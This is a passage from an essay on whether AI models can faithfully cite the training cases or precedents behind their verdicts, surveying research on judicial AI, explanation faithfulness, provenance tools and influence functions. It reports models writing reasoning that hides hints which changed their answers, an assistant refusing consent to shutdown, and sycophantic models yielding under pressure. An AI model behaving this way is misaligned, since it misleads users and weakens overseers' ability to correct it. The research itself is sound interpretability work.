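Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Its decisions were strongly affected by the precedent but not by the defendant's character, so it resembled the students rather than the judges. To make it behave more like a judge, the researchers then asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

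On this test, GPT-4o's stated reasons matched its behaviour better than the judges' reasons matched theirs. It cited the precedent, and changing the precedent changed its decision. However, GPT-4o could read the precedent in its prompt, so the experiment did not test whether it could name the training texts behind a verdict. The original experiment had also been published years earlier, so the model may have seen a description of it in training.

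Posner and his collaborators have since tested newer models on a question about which state's law governs an accident. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that human judges were inconsistent on this question and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. Where the law is a flexible standard, though, a judge who departs from the obvious answer may be using discretion that the standard allows rather than making a mistake.

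Posner suggests that the models behave this way because their training texts include judicial opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of law but not the motives and pressures behind the decisions. If the opinions in the war crimes experiment are typical, such texts discuss precedent at length and leave out any sympathy for the defendant. A model that learned from them might take the official story literally and decide as the opinions claim judges decide, which is roughly what GPT-4o did. Or it might learn to write opinions in that style regardless of what affects its decisions. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who relies on the model's citations, because they could not detect the problem by reading its opinions.

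Other experiments suggest that models do respond to legally irrelevant features, at least in other roles. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined two human biases. The halo effect here is the tendency to think better of someone because of their prestige, and the virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see a person as more moral because someone has wronged them. Compared with humans, the models showed a smaller halo effect but a larger virtuous victim effect. So finding that one irrelevant feature doesn't affect a model is little evidence that another won't.

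In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case fixed while varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement, and collected 432,000 decisions with written rationales. Emotional appeals sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors treated them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political ideology Wu assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Part of this effect is role-play, since a model told to be a conservative or liberal juror ought to answer like one. Still, the effect shows that GPT-4o's formalism depends on its having the role of a judge, and a user who asks about a partner's phone assigns no such role.

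Some effects of this kind are appropriate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a legal decision-maker must be open to the parties' arguments but should not favor the side with the better advocate. They therefore study legal content and rhetorical form separately, much as the feature condition requires. The assistant should take notice if the user argues that the partner once agreed to share all passwords, but not if the user merely puts the same request more eloquently.

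### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the best available record of how they reached a verdict. Researchers have tested this reasoning with nearly the same design that Spamann and Klöhn used on judges. They change an irrelevant detail in the question, select the cases where the answer changes as a result, and check whether the reasoning mentions that detail.

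In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both rates were higher than the judges' rate of zero, but they may be out of date because much stronger models have since replaced these two.

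A different test checks explanations that name part of the input. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two older open models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Tulu-2, to classify short texts and then name the word that mattered most. For "I hate waking up early", a model might answer "negative" and name "hate". The researchers then blanked out the named word and asked again. They counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. On the sentiment of tweets, only 12% of the smaller model's explanations passed.

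This sounds terrible, but the test is hard to pass. Doi and colleagues also measured the effect of every word $w$ in a text $x$ directly, as the drop in the probability of the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ when they blanked out that word:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the largest effect changed the answer in only about 34% of the texts. In the rest, the other words were presumably enough to support the same answer, as the remaining cases were in the toy model. The 12% is therefore better compared with 34% than with 100%, which means the model named a decisive word about a third as often as there was one to name.

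The researchers then trained the models to name the word with the largest measured effect, which raised the smaller model's score on tweets from 12% to 30%. Training on the correct classifications did not produce this gain, so the models had learned something specific to explaining. The gains usually carried over to other kinds of explanation, but results varied. On news topics, the smaller model's score for naming words fell from about 25% to 20%.

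Doi and colleagues trained their model on explanations drawn from its own behaviour, rather than the human-written explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. A developer could try the same with citations by computing which training cases influenced each of thousands of answers, then teaching the assistant to name them. But computing accurate influence scores takes a lot of computation, and the extra training would change the assistant, so the scores would describe an earlier version of it. Doi and colleagues could check their new model by blanking out input words again, whereas checking the influence of training cases would require another round of retraining.

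### Asking a model to name its sources

An ordinary model can't reliably identify where it learned something, partly because its training text rarely carries a label it could repeat. In 2024, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed a remedy called source-aware training. They first attach an identifier to each document, so that the model learns to associate the document's contents with that identifier. They then fine-tune the model on examples that pair an answer with the identifier of a supporting document. The model can then cite a document without searching for it, because the association is stored in its weights.

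They tested this on documents about invented people, where they knew which document held each fact. In 2025, Yukun Huang and colleagues extended the idea and found that models cited more accurately if their training restated each fact in many ways and had them practise recalling both the fact from its source and the source from the fact.

Both projects check whether the cited document contains the fact. If a fact appears in only one document, a correct citation comes close to showing that the model learned it there. But thousands of texts may support a value judgment, and an assistant could correctly cite any of them even if its judgment did not depend on that text.

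The model also learns to produce the identifier through training, as it does its other outputs. An assistant might learn to cite the diary's identifier in answers about privacy, while its verdict depends on something else. The verdict could even come from pretraining and the habit of citing from fine-tuning. A retraining test could show whether the two are connected, but neither project ran one for a moral judgment.

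Source-aware training is more useful for narrower purposes. A user could look up the cited document and read it, which most models don't currently allow. If the identifier points to a text that contradicts the model's answer, or to nothing, the user knows at once something is wrong.

### An opinion as a public justification

A lawyer could reply that all these experiments apply the wrong standard. A judicial opinion publicly states the grounds for a decision rather than describing the judge's psychology, and the losing party, higher courts and later judges can examine those grounds. If the precedent and the statute support affirming the conviction, the decision is lawful, whatever the judge felt about the defendant. On this view, the assistant's citations likewise need only be good arguments, and nobody would need to look inside the model.

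The reply is right about what gives an opinion its legal force, and courts would hardly function if every appeal became an inquiry into the judge's feelings. Giving reasons may also improve decisions. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, explain that courts give reasons partly to constrain judges' discretion, since having to write reasons down and answer for them should encourage judges to think carefully and follow the law more closely. They add that courts give few or no reasons for many decisions.

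However, the war crimes experiment shows what this kind of review can miss. Suppose the law leaves a case open, so that a competent judge could write a sound opinion either way. One judge affirms because he dislikes the defendant, and another reverses because she feels sorry for a different defendant. A higher court will find respectable reasons in either opinion. The unequal treatment appears only when somebody compares many decisions. Legal systems do take some account of motives. A judge with a personal interest in a case must usually step aside, even if she could write an excellent opinion.

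Some critics argue that the defence cannot extend to machines. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi contends that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that these cannot supply the rationales a valid decision needs. But this objection concerns how the output was produced, which is irrelevant for judges under the public-justification view. Anyone who accepts that view for humans therefore needs a further reason to reject it for machines.

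*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a text, whether written by a human or a computer, needs something more than words on a page to be a legitimate act of legal interpretation, and that supporters of language models have not plausibly explained what that would be. Much of a judge's legitimacy comes from the institution around her. She holds an office, she must hear both sides, and other people can reverse her decisions.

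An assistant that cites cases would need some of this before it could use the judge's defence. Someone would need the power to review and correct its verdicts, and the corrections would have to affect later answers. Its stated reasons would also have to bind it in later cases, as they do in Horty's model, but an ordinary assistant usually starts each conversation without a record of what it told other users, so it can ignore a reason it gave earlier. And since no opposing lawyer is present when a user asks about a phone, the assistant would have to look for the best opposing cases itself and show them too.

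It would also have to change what it claims. A judge who cites a precedent says that it supports the ruling. She doesn't have to say that she would have ruled differently without it. "These three conversations support the view that you shouldn't read the messages" is the same kind of claim, and the user can assess it by reading the conversations. But "My judgment came from these three conversations" is a claim about cause, and public review can't make it true. The defence therefore works only for a citation that makes no claim about where the judgment came from. For such a citation, it doesn't matter to the user whether the cases came from the training data or the assistant found them in a library.

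Models are easier than judges to test repeatedly. Spamann and Klöhn could ask each judge to decide the appeal only once, and they needed 299 judges to measure the effect of a horizontal precedent with any precision. Engineers can ask the same assistant the question about the phone thousands of times. They can add to the prompt a ruling for or against reading the messages, make the user sound kind or controlling, and count how often each change alters the verdict and how often the written reasons mention it. If the user's tone affects the verdict but the reasons never mention it, the developer has found a hidden influence of the kind an appeal court would miss because it reads one opinion at a time.

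## Systems built to decide from stored cases

Putting a ruling in the prompt is a way to build an assistant as well as to test one. If the assistant receives the diary, the letters and the email along with the user's question, nobody has to work out what it learned from them in training, because their text is in the prompt when it answers. Other developers attach a separate program that searches the training data for precedents, or build comparison with stored cases into the model's own calculation. Any of these systems could show the user the same three conversations, but the citation would mean something different in each.

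### Cases supplied with the question

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, had a language model decide from past decisions instead of written rules. A search finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then reads each of these cases separately, along with the decision people made in it, and marks the case as relevant or not. The answer is the most common decision among the relevant cases, and the most similar case breaks a tie.

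They tried this on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic social media posts would seem to two groups of people. In four of the five groups, the model matched the group's decisions 21 to 33 percentage points more often this way than when it worked from written guidelines. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute, the gain was about 11 points and was not statistically significant. That forum's subject is the closest of the five to the question about the phone, although the task was to moderate its comments, not to settle its disputes.

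Human participants who followed the same steps gained 16 to 23 points in the same four groups, though the result for one community comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang also asked these participants for their own decision after they had marked the relevant cases. In the four groups where the count had helped, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, and participants fairly often decided against the useful cases they had marked.

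The count uses only the selected cases, so the cases it cites did produce the answer. But selecting them is already part of the decision, because Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case that supports a similar decision in the new one. GPT-4 Turbo is also given the outcome of each past case. If it is already likely to answer "wrong", it could mark the diary case as relevant because that case was decided the same way. Engineers could check this by swapping the recorded decisions and seeing whether the model still selects the same cases.

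The method also records no reasons, because Chen and Zhang save effort by asking only whether a case is a good precedent, not why. If three cases counted against reading the messages and none in favor, the user would not know whether consent or privacy made those three relevant.

Any such system needs a good store of cases. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build one. Its example is an assistant that answers legal questions.

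1. Researchers collect real questions as seed cases. They gathered 33, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice.
2. Experts discuss which features of each case affect how the assistant should respond. Twenty legal experts did this in six workshops. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, they named features such as whether children play the games.
3. A language model writes new versions of each case that vary one of these features.
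4. Members of the public rate several kinds of response to each case, from a refusal to specific advice, and correct versions that make no sense.

The third step could supply matched pairs for testing features, but the published examples are unsuitable because the tone changes along with the feature. One version begins "I operate a successful online mobile game company" and another "I am the proprietor of a prominent online mobile game company". To isolate consent, engineers would have to keep the rest of the wording fixed.

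### Deleting and rewriting a supplied case

Supplied cases have one great practical advantage, which is that engineers can remove them without retraining anything. If $q$ is the question and $C$ is the set of cases in the prompt, the effect of case $c$ is

$$\delta(c) = p(\text{wrong} \mid q, C) - p(\text{wrong} \mid q, C \setminus \{c\})$$

Three cases make only eight possible sets, so engineers can ask the question a thousand times with each set. Suppose two assistants both cite the diary, the letters and the email, and the tests give these results.

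| Cases in the prompt | Assistant A answers "wrong" | Assistant B answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 40% |
| Diary only | 89% | 75% |
| Letters and email | 90% | 85% |
| All three | 90% | 90% |

Assistant A had its answer before it read anything, so the cases it cites did not affect that answer. Assistant B's answer did depend on the cases, but removing the diary alone lowers its figure by only 5 points because the other two cases contain the same lesson. Removing one case at a time would therefore make the two assistants look more alike than they are.

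Real models sometimes behave like assistant A. In 2024 Jonas Wallat and colleagues named this "post-rationalization" and reported that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. They tested a model that is now old on factual questions, so the figure may not hold for current assistants. But the risk seems greater for a question like the one about the phone, because most assistants probably have a firm view on it from training.

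In the removal test, engineers should replace the diary case with an unrelated conversation of similar length, because shortening a prompt may itself change the answer. The result also depends on where they delete the case. If they delete it from the store in Chen and Zhang's system, the sixteenth most similar case moves up into the search results and may support the same verdict. Deleting it there tests whether the system needed the diary case in particular, while removing it only from the final count tests how much it contributed to this answer.

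Chen and Zhang ran something close to the second test to find out how many cases the search should supply. They dropped the selected cases that a smaller search would have missed and counted again. Accuracy stopped rising at three cases in one group and at five in another, but was still improving at ten in a third. They measured overall accuracy, but the same recount would show whether the diary had affected a particular decision.

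Engineers can test the feature condition by putting matched versions of the diary conversation in the prompt, one based on consent and one on trust, instead of training a copy of the assistant on each. If the two versions lead to different answers about a partner who has consented but would be hurt, the stated reason affected those answers. The effect should be easier to measure than it was for MAGIC with single training passages, because one case in a prompt can change an answer a great deal and engineers can repeat the question many times. They would still need several paraphrases to learn whether the assistant was responding to the lack of consent or just to the word "consent".

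An assistant that passed these tests could truthfully say that it would have answered differently without these cases, and that the lack of consent in them mattered. It couldn't say that its values came from them, because something in its training taught it to treat a daughter's refusal as relevant to a partner's phone, and the prompt doesn't show what that was. Stored cases have an advantage on authority, since a developer can choose whose decisions to include. The developer can also remove a bad case quickly, which affects later answers immediately.

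### A justification for someone else's output

Many companies will not let outsiders look inside a model or change its prompt. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, designed a method for this situation. It requires only the model's training data, its output, and information about which outcome each feature favours, as in Horty's model. It works only where there are two possible outcomes.

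A program takes the model's output as given and plays out a legal argument about it. The proponent cites a training case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. A difference is relevant only if it makes the new case weaker than the precedent. With $\text{pro}$ for the factors that favour the outcome and $\text{con}$ for those against it, the relevant differences between precedent $c$ and new case $f$ are

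$$D(c,f) = \big(\text{pro}(c) \setminus \text{pro}(f)\big) \cup \big(\text{con}(f) \setminus \text{con}(c)\big)$$

The opponent points out these differences or cites a case that went the other way, and the proponent has to answer every objection. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, a company won a claim for stolen trade secrets because the defendant had deceived it. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead, and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. The opponent objects to both differences. The proponent replies that bribery is also a dishonest method and that people could have found the information elsewhere in the earlier case too, and with those two substitutions the precedent covers the new case.

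This is useful because it lists what a person must accept to accept the output. Someone who thinks bribery is less serious than deceit can see exactly where they disagree. But the program would have justified the opposite output just as easily. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if the data contains at least one case that has the outcome being defended and shares a factor favouring that outcome with the new case. This is because the proponent may reply that a difference between the cases doesn't matter, without naming anything that makes up for it. They admit that such a justification is weak.

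Suppose a closed model outputs the verdict that reading the partner's messages is wrong, and the program cites the diary. If the model had approved, the program could have cited the husband who was told he may read his wife's messages. Deleting the diary from the program's data would change the citation but not the verdict, because the model doesn't use the program. The diary may have influenced the model in training, but the program can't determine whether it did. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how another, more interpretable model can justify the prediction. The program can't establish that the feature condition is met either. Consent appears in the argument because somebody listed it as a factor, but the closed model may have responded to the phrase "would it be wrong".

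Their experiments with data on mushrooms, telephone customers and applicants to a master's programme show that the choice of precedent can be largely arbitrary. An outcome had on average 77 to 106 equally good precedents, depending on the dataset. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, reduced these averages to between 2 and 6 by choosing the precedents with the fewest differences from the new case and then, among those, the ones with the most features in common with it. They also worked out when strengths may compensate for weaknesses. For example, a five-year age difference between two offenders might be too small to matter, but a thirty-year difference might be large enough, so a sensible rule has to consider the values in both cases. These changes make a citation less arbitrary but don't connect it to the model's real reasons, and van Woerkom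 and colleagues warn that a justification that doesn't reflect those reasons "runs a high risk of becoming a rationalization."

A good precedent is not strong evidence that the output is correct. On the full customer data, Prakken and Ratsma found a precedent with no relevant differences for 97% of a model's correct predictions and 94% of its incorrect ones. For the applicants, the figures were 95% and 69%. Some data suit this kind of reasoning better than others, which van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) examine in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. More than half of the customer cases conflicted with another case in the data, because customers with almost the same contract may stay or leave for reasons nobody recorded. A cancelled contract is also a precedent only in a loose sense, because the customer was not deciding anything about anyone else.

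### Letting the precedents make the decision

The same method can make the decision itself, which makes its citations much more meaningful. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) tested this on four datasets in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. In their version, the proponent can no longer simply dismiss a difference, and a higher-ranked strength must outweigh any weakness in the new case. The program tries to justify each outcome in turn. If it can justify only one, it chooses that outcome. If it can justify both or neither, it chooses the one more common in the data.

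The paper ranks features in two ways. The table gives results for the one that did better on most datasets, alongside results for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret.

| What the program predicts | Precedent method | Random forest | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Cases with only one outcome justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a master's programme | 92% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
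| Whether a customer leaves | 77% | 79% | 73% | 71% |
| Whether a terrorist attack was a suicide attack | 95% | 98% | 95% | 76% |
| Whether an offender reoffends | 67% | 66% | 66% | 14% |

On three of the four datasets, the accuracy figures are about what plain guessing would achieve. Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. On measures that allow for this, the precedent method did better than the random forest on admissions but much worse on suicide attacks. More important for citations, the program could justify both outcomes for 86% of the offenders (last column), so the fallback rule made the decision. Citing a precedent for one of those predictions would be misleading, even though a valid argument from that precedent exists.

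When the program could justify only one outcome, precedent determined the decision. This happened for 14% of offenders, and the method was right for 75% of them, compared with 71% for the random forest on the same people.

If a program of this kind judged the phone question and only "wrong" survived the argument, it could truthfully report that the diary supported the verdict and that lack of consent outweighed the user's suspicion. Anyone could delete the diary and run the argument again, although the flatmate's letters might then decide the outcome instead. The feature that decides the case is also explicit, because the program can't respond to wording that nobody has coded as a factor. The coding and the ranking remain doubtful. Peters and colleagues derived their rankings from another model's estimates of each feature's importance, and acknowledge that this leaves a black box in the process.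 The claim that consent outweighs suspicion would then be a statistical finding about the stored cases rather than anybody's considered judgment, so it would do little to meet the authority condition.

### Prototypes inside a neural network

Prototype networks are neural networks with a built-in comparison to training cases, so people don't have to code the factors by hand. The most studied ones classify images. The network turns an image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers, and compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are patches taken from training images. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight for each class, and adds up the results for each class. The usual explanation shows the user the most similar prototypes.

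*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation can mislead even though the network does use the prototypes in its calculation. In the paper's example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
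|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The network classifies the first image as royal, with scores of 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the second as emperor, with scores of 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The closest prototype for both images is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8 in each case. An explanation that cites only the top prototype would therefore be the same for two different classifications.

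Their remedy is to add prototypes until no image that fits the explanation could receive a different class. For the first image, two are enough. If the royal's beak scores 8 and the next highest prototype, the emperor's neck patch, scores 3, no other prototype can score above 3. Even in the worst case, royal wins by 95 to 81. The second prototype is evidence for emperor, and it must be included to show how weak that evidence was. A complete citation for the phone verdict might likewise have to include the strongest case in favour of reading the messages.

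*Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to newer networks that measure similarity in other ways. The number of prototypes an explanation needs is not known in advance, so a fixed list of three can be too short for one image and longer than necessary for another.

A text version of such a network could give the user an accurate account of how it compared the question with a passage from the diary conversation and how much that comparison added to the score for "wrong". This is a strong form of dependence, but it applies to the finished network's calculation, not to its training. If engineers removed the diary and retrained the network, it might use a passage from the letters as its prototype and give the same verdict.

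It is harder to tell which feature caused a match than the penguin example suggests. Soria and colleagues added the names "royal's beak" and "neck patch" for readers, and the network neither receives nor produces such names. It only computes how close two lists of numbers are. As with any similarity search, a match with the diary passage could therefore come from its wording as easily as from the lack of consent. Training also selects a prototype because it is typical of its class, and a typical case can contain bad advice.

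### Concepts that add up to an answer

Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs, has labels for what it computes with. Madsen and colleagues used an automatic system to tag more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to pass its predictions through them. The score for a possible next token $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c g_c(y) + r(y)$$

where $g_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $r(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "wrong" is 4.0, made up of 2.0 from lack of consent, 1.1 from privacy and 0.9 from the remainder. Removing the consent concept would reduce the score to exactly 2.0. If "fine" had a score of 3.0 and owed nothing to consent, the more probable answer would change. Because the score is a plain sum, the explanation predicts the result of this intervention with no error at all, which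 neither influence functions nor written reasoning can offer.

The concept layer's drawbacks seem modest. It takes up 4% of the model's weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In tests across a thousandfold range of computation, the loss in performance stayed roughly constant. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction went through the concepts rather than the remainder.

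A concept's label can be inaccurate even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the numbers correctly predict the effect of an intervention, from semantic faithfulness, where the label correctly describes what the concept encodes. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes information about gender. A concept labelled "lack of consent" could similarly encode a stern tone, or the fact that the question is about a couple. The contribution of 2.0 would then be correct, but the stated reason would be incomplete. Matched pairs would again be the way to check for this.

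The sum also begins late in the calculation, because the concept layer sits between the main network and the output. It shows that a lack of consent raised the score for "wrong", but not why the network detected a lack of consent. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

The greater problem for a case-provenance explanation is that the exact part concerns concepts, not cases. Steerling-8B finds training texts by similarity, with no claim that they influenced the answer. A user who sees "lack of consent" above the diary conversation will naturally conclude that the model learned from the diary that consent matters. But the concept may have contributed to the answer even if the diary made no difference. To test for a connection, engineers could retrain the model without the diary and check whether the consent concept's contribution falls. They could also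 estimate that change with an influence function, taking $g_c(y)$ as the behaviour to explain.

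## Tracing tools in use and what readers conclude from them

Steerling-8B shows users training text that resembles its answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the places where a model's answer repeats its training text word for word. It works on the language models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes all of their training data. Outsiders could not build the same tool for most commercial models, because the developers don't release the training data.

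### Word-for-word matches

OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents, about 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of OLMo 2 32B's training. It works in five steps.

1. It finds the passages of the answer that also appear verbatim in the training data. It takes the longest version of each and stops at the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps only the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
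3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the question and the answer, and colours them to show three levels of relevance.

The search is fast because the tool's index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a passage is like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the neighbouring entries show the longest match. Tracing an answer of average length, 458 tokens, takes about 4.5 seconds.

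The second step decides much of what the user sees. The tool scores a passage $s$ by multiplying together the frequencies $p(t)$ of its tokens in the training data, and keeps the passages with the lowest scores:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Five everyday words that each make up one token in 200 give a score of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. Three rare words that each make up one token in a million give $10^{-18}$, and OLMoTrace ranks the shorter phrase higher because its score is lower. If the assistant mentioned in passing that the partner's messages were end-to-end encrypted, OLMoTrace might highlight "end-to-end encrypted" but not "has not consented". It also could not find a training text that made the same argument about consent in other words.

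Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as a cause of the answer, or as citations or evidence for it. They do assume that texts with overlapping wording are likely to be influential, but they did not test this. Ai2 has described the tool more boldly elsewhere. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said the tool turned "a black box to a glass box", and Ai2 wrote in its December 2025 newsletter that the tool traces outputs "back to their source". A user who reads only the newsletter could easily assume that a matching document explains why the model gave its answer.

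Matches are more informative when the wording needs explaining. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that one Ai2 model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Ai2 traced the claim to data from the later stages of training and made changes for its next model. Few texts would contain that false statement, so a match helps identify its source. A match for "don't read other people's letters" is less informative because a great many texts contain some version of it.

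The December newsletter still listed OLMoTrace as a feature of the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can try the institute's models, and Ai2 was still adding to the site in August 2026, according to that month's newsletter. Newer tools try to find sources even when the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other programs also contained. Paraphrasing an argument about privacy would break up matches in the same way.

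### Texts behind a refusal to be shut down

Influence functions can pick out training texts that share almost no wording with an answer. Grosse and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a reply from an early Anthropic assistant. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers ranked texts by their influence on this reply in models of several sizes.

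In a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a news story about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Larger models also generalised more across languages, so that English texts influenced the same exchange translated into Korean and Turkish.

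Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions in its training text. They saw only weak evidence against the alternative that it had learned to plan for its own survival, because if a model learns a skill from a very large number of texts, none of them might rank near the top.

Even the top texts had small effects. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the text would make the whole reply about 11% more probable, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. The order of phrases also mattered. A text that mentioned the first President of the United States and then named George Washington strongly influenced the answer to a question about the first President, but the influence fell sharply when the name came first. If the same holds for value judgments, a conversation that opens with "never read another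 person's diary" and then describes the situation might get a low score.

Nobody retrained the model without the scene with Hal, so we don't know whether the reply depended on it, however satisfying the explanation is. The models in the study were also smaller than the assistant that wrote the reply, and they had not been fine-tuned. The researchers say the scores concern how the model learned to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave it.

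The researchers also filtered most of the examples they discuss. They generally passed over high-ranking texts whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, although they did not know whether such texts reflected an error or a real effect. They also asked crowdworkers to read the unfiltered top texts for several replies, and the workers still found most of them relevant. This is evidence that the citations were plausible, but not that they were faithful.

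Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a later project in which Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty studied the model Olmo 3's ability to reason about people's feelings, intentions and everyday moral choices. They scored about 5.7 million of its 1.26 billion training documents and combined the scores into 576 categories. Literature, customer support and other writing about personal dealings influenced this ability more than they influenced the model's scientific knowledge. The researchers then went further than the earlier work by making the model unlearn the most influential literature documents. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

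Unlearning adjusts a finished model, so it is still not a full retraining test. But the comparison with random literature gives the ranking some causal support, which the ranking for the shutdown reply lacks. The ranking supports a modest claim, that a kind of writing contributed to a general ability. On similar evidence, an assistant could say that fiction contributed a good deal to its views on privacy, but not that those views came from the diary.

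### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

A citation can also mislead by pointing to the wrong stage of training. Suppose the user replies that the partner wouldn't mind, and the assistant drops its objection. Many researchers attribute this kind of sycophancy to preference training, because human raters tend to like answers that agree with them. If the assistant cited a rater's choice as the origin of its change of mind, it would be repeating this common explanation.

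*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested that account on three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One of its three tests used requests for advice, including posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. This test measured how often the model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

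| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

The other two tests measured whether a model agrees with the user's opinions and whether it gives up a correct answer under pressure. In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came after preference training, when a final stage of reinforcement learning added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's score for agreeing with users' opinions.

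This seems to conflict with the experiment by Blank and colleagues, in which preference training more than doubled the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to a factual objection. The most likely reason is that the tests differ. Yang and colleagues pressed the models with up to four kinds of rebuttal, ending with citations, and OLMo 3 was already giving in 60.5% of the time before preference training. So preference training can make a model yield more easily to mild pressure even if it adds little under strong pressure. A small increase after preference training also does not prove that the preference data had little power to cause the behaviour, because fine-tuning came first and may have taught something that preference training would otherwise have taught.

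Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each dataset activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning sets. The researchers do not treat these scores as proof of causation. They also note that much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had already gone through preference training, so human raters may have contributed indirectly.

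In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones. A tool that searched only this data would therefore find plausible examples to cite, even though the model had developed most of its sycophancy before it was trained on any of them.

### Choosing which few examples to show

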